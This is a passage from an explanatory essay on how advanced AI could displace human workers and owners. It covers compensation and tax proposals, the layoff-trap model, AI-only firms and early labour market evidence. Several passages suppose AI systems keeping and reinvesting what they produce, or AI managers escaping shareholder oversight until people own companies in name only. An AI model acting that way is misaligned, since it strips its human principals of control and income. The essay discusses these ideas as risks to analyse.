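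Restoring cognitive workers' total income would take a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare, its main pension and health programmes for older people. Everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off than without AI. But Korinek and colleagues know of no transfer on this scale in response to new technology. They add that when Chinese imports eliminated jobs in some American regions, compensation mostly did not happen on its own.

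Alex Tabarrok finds this too pessimistic. Much of the adjustment can happen without anyone changing occupation, because accountants can retire and young people can train as nurses instead, though this takes longer than four years. Governments could also tax consumption instead of wages. If workers receive 45 percent of income, they also do about 45 percent of the spending in the long run, so moving a dollar of tax from wages to consumption saves them 55 cents. Governments have also paid out large sums before. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid slave owners roughly 5 percent of GDP after it abolished slavery.

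The tax shift would lower taxes on wages, which wouldn't help people who no longer earn any. The British example shows that a government can pay for compensation on this scale. But the money went to wealthy slave owners and none went to the people they had enslaved, and the owners had far more political influence than most unemployed office workers do.

Whether a larger economy makes up for labour's smaller share also depends on how quickly investors can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital responds fairly quickly, since investors around the world pay for computing capacity and builders can finish it in a year or two. If it responds much more slowly, output in the extreme scenario rises by 21 percent and the labour share falls to 41 percent, which leaves workers as a group with about a sixth less than they would have had without AI. If investors can add unlimited capital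 at the usual return, workers end up with about a sixth more.

The worst case is AI that replaces many people without raising output much. In one such calculation, output rises by only 7 percent, and compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 percent of the gain.

Korinek and colleagues end their scenarios at 2030 largely because their model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Builders and electricians gain so much in these scenarios because no machine can do their work, so the scenarios are a poor guide to what would happen after AGI. In Restrepo's model, growth would keep wages up even as the labour share approached zero, but in Barnett's model wages would eventually fall despite growth, and people would have to live on something else.

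### Taxes on land and capital

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that compensating workers would only do what a perfect insurance market would have done. People who didn't yet know whether they would be inventors or clerks would have wanted insurance against a technology that made clerks' work worthless, and under that insurance the winners would now be paying the losers. Nobody could buy such insurance, partly because it is hard to write a contract about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

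They suggest paying for the compensation by taxing the gains of people who own fixed factors such as land. Such a tax does little damage, because landlords can't respond by producing less land or moving it abroad.

A land tax would raise plenty of money once land had become very scarce, but too little for people who lost their wages before then. Trammell points out that a tax on natural resources can't raise more than those resources earn, which is currently no more than about 5 percent of income. In an economy that produces $90,000 per person a year, that would be at most $4,500 each, less than the $5,500 that a person in the earlier example needs. In the thousandfold example, where land is much scarcer, there is one acre for each of the original workers, and a tax of half the rent would pay each of them about $2,500 a day.

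Trammell recommends a steeply progressive tax on all capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones. This would slow growth, because growth in an automated economy depends on how much people save. But redistribution would become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep much of what they earn to give them a reason to work hard.

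But investors can move capital to countries with lower taxes, and faster growth makes this easier. Suppose two countries have equal capital, one raises its tax, and investors put all their new money into the other. At a return of 5 percent, the low-tax country takes about a decade to have twice as much capital as the other. At 100 percent, it takes less than a year. Robot factories would not need to be near skilled workers, and some might even operate in international waters or in space. Trammell concludes that an effective tax would need strong international coordination, which would be harder than it is today because a successful tax haven could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

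Governments could also give people a stake in the companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the AI developer Anthropic mentions basic income, sovereign wealth models and equity-sharing schemes as possible responses to unprecedented unemployment, but says it is less certain what would work in that case. If a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned pool of investments, gave citizens voting shares, they would have some control over companies as well as an income. A basic income alone would not give them that control.

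Money may also be a poor substitute for a job. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that if people get meaning from their work, subsidising jobs would be better than paying people an income.

### Incomes tied to resource prices, and land people may not sell

A payment that is generous today might not cover the cost of land later. In the thousandfold example, $60 a day rents three acres at the start and about a hundredth of an acre at the end. A government that raised the payment only in line with the price of produced goods would not notice the problem. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore propose an income that rises with the prices of scarce resources such as land and energy.

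Korinek and Stiglitz also consider letting people keep the resources themselves. People start out owning much of the land, and if the law forbade them to transfer it, they could keep living and growing food on it however much its price rose. Korinek and Stiglitz call this a human "reservation" in a world dominated by AI. Because people use energy up, each person would instead need a permanent right to a regular supply of it.

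The law would have to forbid sales because people would be tempted to sell. Suppose a field earns $1,000 a year in rent. An owner who wants a return of 10 percent values it at $10,000, while a more patient buyer who accepts 2 percent values it at $50,000. Both gain if the field sells for $30,000. If the buyer can also earn three times as much from the field, it is worth $150,000 to them, and they can make an offer that is even harder to refuse. Korinek and Stiglitz expect that AI systems could be more patient and more productive than people.

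Nobody has cheated the seller in this example, but once the seller has spent the money, their children have neither the field nor wages to buy another. Trammell argues more generally that in a fully automated economy, a family that spends its capital could almost never earn it back.

A ban on sales would have to cover long leases too, since a lease of 999 years is practically a sale. It would also lower the value of people's land, because the highest bidders could not buy it. And it would not help anyone who has no land, unless the government gave them some.

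### Why owners could fall behind without selling

People could also lose their position without selling anything to AI. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Millidge, 2024) compares them to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the government. New factories and railways needed huge investments, so aristocrats seemed best placed to profit from them. Yet within one or two centuries, they had become minor figures at best.

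Millidge argues that they failed because the most profitable capital took new forms. Much of the growth came from new firms, some of which started with a small loan and expanded by reinvesting their profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy in. Modern index funds similarly leave out most start-ups.

Landlords also lacked information about factories. They knew roughly what a field would yield, so they could charge a tenant farmer nearly everything beyond the farmer's own needs. They could not do the same to a factory owner, who knew much better than the landlord did what the factory would earn. Millidge thinks independent AI systems could likewise keep part of what they produce and invest it, even if people owned all the capital at the start.

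Small losses of this kind add up. If the original owners' share shrinks by 1 percent in each round of investment, they own half of all capital after 69 rounds. If it shrinks by half each time, which Millidge considers closer to historical experience, they own less than 1 percent after seven rounds.

People could still become richer as their share of the economy shrinks. If the economy quadruples in each round while their share halves, their wealth doubles each time and is 128 times as large after seven rounds. Millidge expects something like this, and thinks almost everyone might live far better than today while humanity's share shrinks towards zero. The extra wealth would buy more manufactured goods, but it could buy less of anything in fixed supply, such as land. If the price of land also quadruples in each round, wealth that could once have bought all the land could buy only 0.8 percent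 of it after seven rounds.

The comparison with the aristocracy has an important weakness, because the industrialists who overtook the landowners were also people. If the law prevents AI systems from owning property, whatever the old owners lose goes to other people, and humanity as a whole keeps its capital. Millidge would go further and prevent AI systems from copying themselves, trading or supporting themselves independently.

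Such laws would need wide support, and owners may not agree on them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Millidge's essay objected that the aristocracy was not a single class with one coherent interest. The same is true of humanity, since an investor might profit from letting an AI system own a company even if people in general were worse off.

Shareholders could also lose control while keeping their shares. They already find it hard to supervise managers, who know much more about the company and have more reason to pay attention to it. If AI systems manage companies faster than people can follow, people may be owners in name only, unless they have their own AI systems to supervise the managers. An AI manager could, for instance, reinvest all the profits for decades and never pay a dividend.

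### Whether governments would still protect people

Owners depend on courts to enforce their rights, and people without property depend even more on the state. Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments build schools, roads and reliable courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. A government that got its revenue from AI companies would lose this incentive. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, but the state would have less reason to fund the schools.

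The name comes from the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion, yet nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, a large body of research links oil with autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth.

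Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil states still need people as soldiers and officials, and they have a reason to develop other industries because their oil may run out. AI could replace the soldiers and officials, and it would keep improving. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that elites who no longer needed the population would have no incentive to support a basic income. He presents this as an extreme scenario that may well be unlikely, but notes that industrial countries built their welfare states to stave off socialist revolution.

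Some resource-rich states have provided for their people much better than others. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, both were then ruled for decades by a single autocrat, and both had resource revenues of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, public services expanded rapidly, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, a small circle around the president kept the money, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

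Neither ruler needed his people's taxes, so taxes cannot explain why Oman did better. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers in such states want above all to stay in power, and set policy according to what they see as threats. Oman is therefore evidence against the idea that a state always neglects people it doesn't need for revenue. It also suggests that people are safer if they can threaten the government, but a government with an army of robots would have less to fear from them.

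Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It was a democracy long before it discovered oil in 1969, and it invests its oil revenue in a public fund. Drago and Laine describe the best outcome after AGI as a richer, more unequal and more static Norway, in which everyone has a high standard of living but few can rise by their own efforts. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, so Norway's example doesn't show how a state would treat citizens whose work it did not need.

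The direction of cause and effect is also in dispute. According to a University of Washington article, the political scientist Menaldo argues that bad institutions lead to resource discoveries, because weak governments offer foreign oil companies generous terms. He thinks oil and minerals can even help poor countries build capable states and democracies. If he is right, countries that already have strong institutions have less to fear from AI revenue itself. But their people would still lose bargaining power, and to a greater degree than in any oil state.

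Trammell suggests that people could have bargaining power even if nobody needed their work, because they might still be able to cause a lot of damage. A society could try to leave them enough of this power to demand a say in its laws. This would be dangerous, because people who simply wanted to destroy the society could also gain that power.

### Property rules that also protect the powerful

Defenders of the ownership argument can reply that the powerful need property rules too. The same law protects a pensioner's hundred shares and a billionaire's million. If a government or company seized the property of small owners, large owners would wonder whether they were next. AI systems that owned property would have the same concern, since they would need contracts to trade with one another. And if ordinary people held only a small part of all wealth, taking it would bring little gain for the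 risk.

Korinek and Stiglitz note that the people who determined and enforced property rights in the past were not always the most intelligent. People might keep their rights over AI systems somewhat more capable than themselves, for example by threatening to switch off the computers. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that this would work if the gap in capability became very large, and compare people in that position to a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults. However, two-year-olds do inherit houses, and courts protect their inheritance because adults want such rules for their own families.

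This protection weakens if the powerful can change the rules without endangering themselves. They could do so without abolishing private property. For example, a company could issue new shares to its managers, diluting everyone else's, or a government could tax homes heavily and data centres lightly.

Respect for existing property also doesn't help the quarter of Americans who have no wealth. They would need the government to tax the rich on their behalf, and the rich could resist the tax by appealing to the same respect for property that protects a pensioner's shares.

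## Are firms forced to replace people with AI?

Both arguments for displacement assume that a firm that keeps people after AI becomes cheaper will fall behind rivals that switch. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes the pressure on managers to switch. Whether this pressure forces firms to do so depends on how much they would save and how long they could survive without those savings.

### What a finished task costs

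A firm needs finished work that it can rely on, so the price of an AI system's first attempt says little about the saving. Suppose, with invented figures, that a claims handler at an insurance company costs $40 an hour and settles one claim an hour. An AI system drafts a decision for $1. A senior colleague, who costs $60 an hour, spends 15 minutes checking each draft and rejects one in five, which the handler then has to do from scratch. The average cost of a finished claim is

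$1 + $15 + 0.2 × $40 = $24

The firm saves $16 per claim, less than the $39 difference between the two prices. It also has to pay for reorganising, including new software, training and severance. If that costs $100,000 and the firm settles 500 claims a month, the savings take just over a year to cover it. A manager who expects much better AI next year might sensibly wait.

If the AI were free, the cost would only fall from $24 to $23, because most of it is the time people spend checking and correcting the work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) base a theory of adoption on the difference between the cost of automating a task, which falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, and the cost of checking the result, which depends on human time. They point out that the first AI products to become popular made things that people can check in seconds, such as chat replies,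 images and short pieces of code.

AI writes most of the code at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but Google DeepMind found that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a person.

A firm can also skip the checking. In the example, an unchecked claim costs $1 plus a fifth of what a mistake costs the insurer, so skipping is cheaper if a mistake costs the insurer less than $115. Suppose a wrong refusal costs the customer $1,000 but the insurer only $50. The insurer then pays $11 per claim instead of $24, and its customers bear most of the harm. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms towards this kind of unchecked work. A law that made insurers pay for the harm would remove the advantage.

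They also expect a shortage of people who can check AI's work. Senior staff learned to spot mistakes by doing routine work when they were junior, and firms that automate this work stop training their successors. Using AI to check AI may not help, because both systems can miss the same errors. This concern seems more serious for disputed insurance claims than for software, where automatic tests catch many errors whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

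The price of AI matters more once checking becomes cheap, and that price depends on how hard AI suppliers compete. In Jackson and Kanik's model (*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, 2026), a single supplier charges more than competing suppliers would, which slows adoption. Fewer workers then lose their jobs to AI and workers' wages fall less, but the economy also produces less.

### The layoff trap

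Workers are also customers, so firms that lay off workers might be reducing their own sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which firms would not hold back even if they all foresaw this.

The model has N identical firms in one industry. A task costs w if a worker does it and c if AI does it, so automating it saves s = w − c. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's products. Laid-off workers make up a fraction η of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by

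ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

All N firms share this loss equally, so the firm that automates the task bears only ℓ/N. If reorganising costs nothing, a firm gains from automating whenever s is greater than ℓ/N, but the firms as a group gain only if s is greater than ℓ.

For example, suppose there are four firms, a worker costs $100 a day and AI costs $40. Workers spend 80 percent of their pay on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs find no other income. Automating a task saves $60 and destroys $80 of sales, $20 for each firm. A firm's daily profit per task then changes as follows:

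| | The other three keep their workers | The other three automate |
|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps its workers | $0 | −$60 |
| The firm automates | +$40 | −$20 |

The firm is $40 better off if it automates, whatever the others do. But when all four automate, each ends up $20 worse off than if none had. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party's best choice leads to a worse result for everyone. A promise to hold back would not help, because each firm would gain by breaking it. A monopolist would keep its workers, because it would bear the whole $80 loss if it automated.

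In practice, some tasks are harder to hand over than others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add a reorganisation cost that rises with the square of the share of tasks a firm automates. With k as the size of this cost, a firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, while the share that would maximise the firms' combined profit is (s − ℓ)/k. Suppose now that laid-off workers recover half of their lost pay, so that ℓ is $40, and that k is $100:

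| Number of firms | Share of tasks each firm automates | Change in daily profit per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | +$2.00 |
| 2 | 40% | $0 |
| 4 | 50% | −$2.50 |
| 10 | 56% | −$4.48 |
| Very many | 60% | −$6.00 |

More competition makes the problem worse, because each firm bears a smaller share of the loss it causes. In a very crowded industry, firms automate three times as much as would be best for them collectively.

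The remedy is a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that falls on the other firms:

tax = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

With four firms, the tax is $30, and each firm reduces its automation from 50 to 20 percent. Most other proposals don't change how much firms automate. A basic income gives people the same amount to spend whether or not a firm automates, and a tax on profits takes the same fraction either way. If two of the four firms agreed to act together, they would automate 40 percent of their tasks, but the other two would still automate 50 percent.

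Retraining can reduce excessive automation by helping laid-off workers regain more of their lost income. If they soon earned as much as before, the problem would disappear, and if they earned more, firms would automate too little. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that workers who lost their jobs in past mass layoffs suffered large, lasting losses of income.

In Jackson and Kanik's model, everyone whom AI replaces finds other work, but at lower pay. The model has three groups of workers: people AI can replace, such as customer service staff; people who help build AI but are also useful elsewhere, such as engineers; and people who neither build AI nor can be replaced by it, such as nurses. Suppose that all three groups are equally important for producing ordinary goods, and that the first two are equally large and equally important for building AI. The first two then earn the same before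 firms adopt AI. When AI has become 73 percent more productive than it was when firms first adopted it, it does all of the first group's work on ordinary goods, and the engineers earn three times as much as the people it has replaced. Those people now help build AI, for instance by testing it. AGI would be able to do that job too, so they could not rely on it for long.

### How serious is the trap?

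The claim that both workers and owners lose from the trap leaves out the benefit of lower prices. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model, firms produce as much after automating as before, so revenue falls only because prices do. Customers get the same goods for less money, but the model counts only the lost revenue and not their gain. They concede that their measure understates how much people can consume when AI also raises output.

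The result also depends heavily on how much workers spend in the industry that lays them off. Few people spend 80 percent of their pay on the products of one industry. If the figure were 2 percent and the other numbers in the second example stayed the same, the trap would hardly exist. Each of four firms would automate almost 60 percent of its tasks, and the best share for them as a group would be 59 percent.

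The industry could instead stand for the whole economy, where workers do spend most of their pay. But then the owners' spending matters too, and the basic model assumes that they spend nothing in the industry. If they put the money they save through layoffs into data centres, construction firms and chip makers gain the customers that shops lose. Korinek's economy of machines producing for machines is an extreme case of this. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas allow owners to spend, the trap gets smaller. With four firms in the second example, if owners spend two thirds of their profits in the industry, each firm automates 40 percent of its tasks instead of 50. That is still twice the share that would be best for the firms as a group.

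The model covers only one period and treats all firms as identical. It could understate the problem because it leaves out how layoffs in one industry reduce sales in others. Over a longer period, more people would find new jobs, and the right tax would fall. If only one country introduced the tax, it might drive automation abroad.

In the basic model, a firm can keep its workers and stay in business. It charges the same price as its rivals but earns less, so it has a strong reason to automate, though its owners could accept lower profits as long as some profit remained. The pressure is greater if AI also produces more per task than a worker does, because firms that automate then take a larger share of sales. Since all the firms automate, none gains an advantage over the others.

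Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for profits that fall during mass layoffs, because a technology that cuts costs should normally raise profits. They say displacement has not yet been large or fast enough for such a test. Individual cases include the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. But executives may prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

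### When new firms do the replacing

AI could also replace people even if existing firms chose to keep their employees. New firms could start with no employees and undercut those that have them. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), Imas, Koh and Legg, who all work at Google DeepMind, examine when this would happen.

They distinguish *competence*, which is how well a person or AI system does individual tasks, from *coordination*, which is how well they work with others. In their main example, the output per worker of a firm with m workers is

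L × exp(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)ʸ⁻¹

where L is the firm's competence and y its average coordination. The middle part grows as workers divide up the work, but soon levels off. The last part shrinks as the firm grows, if y is less than one, because people spend more time in meetings and details get lost between them. The most productive size for a firm is

m = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

This gives six workers if y is 0.75 and 16 or 17 if it is 0.9. If y is one or more, there is no limit, and a larger firm is always more productive.

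A firm's competence depends on its mix of people. In the example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. The firm needs both skills, and a low score in one outweighs a high score in the other, so a coder alone has a competence of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers has a competence of 5. An AI system that scores 4 at both tasks is therefore better than either person alone but worse than the team. This could explain why AI that beats individual experts in tests has not replaced the firms that employ them.

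But the team's advantage can disappear quickly. Suppose that a worker and a copy of the AI each cost one unit. A team of six coders and writers produces 13.8 units per worker. An AI-only firm of the best size produces the following amounts:

| AI's coordination | Output per copy |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 12.2 |
| 0.85 | 13.7 |
| 0.90 | 15.6 |

All twelve coders and writers in the example have jobs until the AI's coordination reaches about 0.85. Then AI-only firms become cheaper, the human firms close, and all twelve lose their jobs at once. The AI has not become better at coding or writing, and no manager has decided to replace anyone. The twelve would have lost their jobs even if every manager had been determined to keep their staff.

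Replacement is gradual when people and AI work in the same firm. In another example, the AI coordinates almost as well as the best human coordinators, and its score for both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4. The firm initially employs the equivalent of 4.6 coders and writers. That number falls as the AI improves, reaching zero at a score of about 3.3. People tend to work in the same firms as AI when their skills complement each other, and in separate firms when one side is better at both the tasks and the coordination.

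When the AI's coordination exceeds one, a single AI firm can supply almost all of a large market, because splitting production among several firms would waste the advantages of size. Human firms may survive in markets too small for those advantages to matter. Imas and colleagues note that regulation, competition among AI providers and limited capacity would probably prevent such dominance in practice. In a companion essay, *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026), they argue that economic transformation depends on thresholds in coordination as well as on AI's skills.

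AI teams seem to be well below that threshold. Imas and colleagues cite 2026 estimates that doubling the number of AI agents raised output by 39 to 60 percent, though these leave out the value of finishing sooner. They also cite a 2025 study in which teams of AI agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of their tasks. AI has improved a great deal since then, and companies have good reason to work on this weakness.

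Lower wages may be an earlier sign of displacement than lost jobs. In the main example, coders and writers earn 30 percent less when AI of fairly ordinary ability enters, but everyone keeps their job. Imas expects that in the real economy, too, AI will affect wages before it affects employment or market structure.

The numbers in these examples are invented, and Imas and colleagues stress that they are not forecasts. The sudden job losses also depend on the model's assumption that new firms enter whenever they could make a profit and existing firms close when they cannot cover their costs. Under that assumption, a tiny cost advantage is enough to replace a whole industry.

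### How long inefficient firms survive

In real markets, firms can survive despite being much less efficient than their competitors. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2011) reports that even within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces almost twice as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. These gaps last for years. *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (Hsieh and Klenow, 2009) found even larger gaps in those two countries, with ratios of more than five to one.

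Some of the gap comes from how firms are run. *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2007) scored the management of 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Bad management was more common where competition was weak, and in family firms that had passed to the eldest son. In a later experiment, Bloom and other researchers gave Indian textile firms free management advice. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year, though the firms could have made most of the changes long before.

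A firm can therefore survive for a long time without using the best available methods. The bookkeeper in the first example cost $3,600 a month more than AI. If the firm spends $200,000 a month in total, keeping the bookkeeper raises its costs by less than 2 percent, which is tiny compared with the differences that already exist between competing firms that stay in business.

Keeping everyone would be much harder. If wages make up 60 percent of a firm's costs and AI can do all the work for a tenth of the price, a rival that switches completely cuts its costs by 54 percent. The firm that keeps its people then spends more than twice as much for the same output. If its plant was already one of the least productive in Syverson's typical industry, it spends about four times as much as the most productive rivals that switch. Firms with such high costs might survive behind trade barriers or with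 subsidies, but few would last in an open market.

Competition therefore puts little pressure on firms to replace people while AI replaces a few jobs in each firm, but that pressure could become very strong after AGI. Syverson's survey also reports that less productive plants are more likely to close, so markets select for efficiency, though slowly and with many exceptions. The evidence comes mostly from manufacturing, and selection may be faster in industries such as software, where a new firm can reach customers everywhere without building a factory.

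### What has happened to jobs so far

The clearest changes are among people at the start of their careers. Imas and colleagues summarise studies in which the number of junior workers in occupations exposed to AI fell by 7.7 to 19 percent, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. One study uses payroll records and another uses résumés and job advertisements. Starting wages fell by 4.2 percent, while senior workers' jobs and pay held steady or improved.

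A US Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), finds a similar pattern among new graduates. For those whose degrees were most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying industries, as Jackson and Kanik's model would predict.

For the workforce as a whole, most studies find much smaller effects. According to Imas and colleagues, chatbots have hardly changed average earnings or hours, and workers' pay has risen by only 3 to 7 percent of the value of the time they save. Firms that adopt AI tend to move people out of routine jobs without employing fewer people overall. But much of this evidence dates from before companies began using AI agents, which can carry out long tasks without help.

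*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) finds that real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower after 2023 in the occupations where AI use was highest, with no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, identified these occupations from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. They compared them with other occupations before and after the spread of AI, using data on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They estimate that 5.8 million workers lost $28 billion a year in pay, or about $4,800 each.

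This fits the prediction that wages change first, but AI may not be the cause. The decline was 24.3 percent for service workers, and there was no significant effect on the highest earners. Many service jobs are manual, so it would be odd for AI to hurt those workers most. Low-paid Americans had also received unusually large raises after the pandemic, and the end of those raises could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

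The lack of an effect on total employment does not contradict the studies of junior workers. If a fifth of the people in an occupation are junior and their number falls by 15 percent, total employment in the occupation falls by only 3 percent, which is easy to miss.

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research organisation, and the group RAISE US suggests that the decline in hiring is now large enough to matter for the whole economy. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

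The report names AI as a possible cause. Other possible causes are the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023 and overhiring by many technology companies during the pandemic. The figure of 1.5 million is based on the assumption that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing at its old rate.

Unemployment would be a poor early warning, because firms can shrink their workforce without dismissing anyone. If a fifth of a department leaves each year and the firm hires no one in their place, the department halves in about three years.

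Online freelancers have had a harder time. Imas and colleagues cite studies in which jobs and earnings on freelance platforms fell after AI chatbots appeared, while the remaining jobs became more complex. We would expect this from the adoption decision, because a client who stops hiring freelance translators has no one to dismiss and nothing to reorganise, so even a small saving is enough to justify switching to AI.

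### What would show that holdouts are losing

These figures show that some firms need fewer people, but not that competition forces them to employ fewer. A firm that stops hiring junior staff may want higher profits. To show that firms have no choice, we would need evidence that firms that keep their staff lose customers or close.

Imas and colleagues cite research finding that start-ups built around AI employ 25 percent fewer people than other start-ups of the same age, and that entry-level workers and managers make up about a 15 percent smaller share of their staff. It would be more useful to know whether these start-ups are taking customers from older firms with more employees, and whether those firms then copy them or go out of business.

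Researchers could follow firms in the same industry that were similar before AI, where some then replaced staff with AI and others didn't. If competition is forcing firms to replace people, those that keep their staff should lose market share, earn lower profits and close more often, and the gap should widen as AI improves. If the firms that keep their staff still have most of their customers after five or ten years, the pressure is weaker than people who predict displacement assume. Customer support would be a good industry to study because thousands of firms are making this choice at the same time.

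Comparing the growth of firms that adopt AI early with that of other firms could be misleading, because well-managed firms may adopt it earlier and would have grown faster anyway. A better test would use differences that managers did not choose. For example, if one American state required a person to approve every insurance claim and its neighbour did not, researchers could see whether insurers based in the first state lost business in markets where insurers from both states compete.

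Imas and colleagues recommend recording how much each firm spends on AI compared with wages. Official statistics count employees, so a firm with ten people and a thousand AI agents looks like a small business. They also recommend testing how output grows as more copies of the same AI work together. If coordination matters as much as they think, an improvement too small to show up in ordinary AI tests could make AI-only firms cheaper than human ones. Employment statistics might then give little warning, since in their example every coder and writer still has a job just before the human firms close.

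## Will buyers pay more for work done by people?

The argument so far has been about firms whose customers care only about price and quality. But some buyers may also want a person to have done the work. For them, work done by AI is a different product, so AI cannot fully replace people by being cheaper. This preference was the only difference between workers and horses that directly protected jobs.

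### Why spending might move towards people

In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas argues that cheap AI would make buyers' preference for work done by people more important. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do today. As food became cheaper, spending shifted to manufactured goods, and later to services. Imas cites an estimate by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes account for over three quarters of such shifts, and changes in relative prices for the rest.

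If AI makes most goods cheap, people will again have money left over. Imas expects them to spend much of it in the *relational sector*, where part of the value of a good or service is that a person provides it. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and handmade goods. Human contact need only be part of the job. In the interview with Patel, Imas describes a doctor after AI has taken over paperwork and other tasks. If patients will pay extra for a person to deliver the diagnosis and support them, the doctor still has a job.

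Rich households already spend this way. The top fifth of American households by income spends about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth, and the ratio is much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. Imas thinks this demand is hard to satisfy because people want things more when others cannot have them. In one of his experiments, participants would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that some of the group, chosen at random, could not get it. In another, people bidding for art prints valued a human-made print 44 percent more when it was the only copy, but an AI-made print only 21 percent more, apparently because they assume that AI can always make another.

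Demand for exclusive things doesn't necessarily benefit workers, though. When people pay more for a house on a beach, the extra money goes to whoever owns the land. Collectors also compete for some AI-made works. According to Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*, a sale of AI art at Christie's in early 2025 brought in more than $700,000, above the auction house's estimates.

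Imas's opening example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided that this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. But Starbucks told Fortune (2026) that its policy is to expand AI wherever it helps staff make drinks and look after customers. The chain's decision is also weak evidence of what its customers would do if a rival without baristas sold coffee at half the price.

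### A market for computer games

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested the preference with real payments. They wanted to know whether people design better products than AI does, and whether buyers pay more for human design as such. Their three studies had 1,025 American participants:

- In Study 1, 296 people each designed three computer games and then bought games from one another.
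- In Study 2, 180 game developers, graphic designers and other creative professionals designed games.
- In Study 3, 549 other people bought games from both groups and from AI.

Designers started with a plain black-and-white game, such as a falling-block game like Tetris. They improved it by sending three messages to an AI coding agent, trying each version before writing the next message. For the AI-only games, a language model wrote a single description of a better game and the same agent built it. The AI could not test or revise the result, which put it at a disadvantage.

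Buyers tried a game and then named the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain original. A computer then drew a random price, which they paid only if it was below their maximum, so they had no reason to misstate what the game was worth to them. Human designers received a bonus equal to the amount buyers named.

In Study 1, buyers would pay an average of $0.47 for a game that AI had designed alone and $0.37 for one that a person had designed. The gap was 0.31 standard deviations, a measure of how much individual valuations vary. The gap was smaller for professionals, whose games buyers in Study 3 valued 0.16 standard deviations below the AI's. Those buyers also rated the AI's games as more fun, more creative and more polished. There was no sign that a few exceptional designers beat the AI's best work. The AI may have done better partly because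 it offered more ideas, since its descriptions averaged 235 words, while professionals wrote 89 words per game and amateurs 60.

The AI's lead was 6.8 cents among buyers who were not told whether a person or an AI had designed each game and 6.0 cents among those who were told, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Buyers who were not told thought AI games were as likely as human ones to have a human designer. Telling buyers in Study 3 that their money would go to the designer made no difference.

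Buyers may still have been willing to pay more for human design, since the reported figures are compatible with a premium of up to about 7 cents, just enough to cancel the AI's lead. The label also described the human designer as having "worked with an AI", so the experiment compared AI directed by a person with AI alone and did not test games programmed by hand. If Imas is right that any AI involvement makes a work seem replaceable, the AI's role in the human-designed games may have removed their premium.

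The designers had expected their games to earn more than the AI's, amateurs by 9 cents and professionals by 17 cents. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that workers who don't expect to be replaced have little reason to retrain in advance. Four fifths of the designers were at least moderately proud of their games. If AI took over the work, they would also lose this source of pride, and national income statistics would not record the loss.

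### Why other studies find a premium

Many studies find that people prefer human work, but the studies often measure stated opinions rather than actual spending. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), for example, 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a person.

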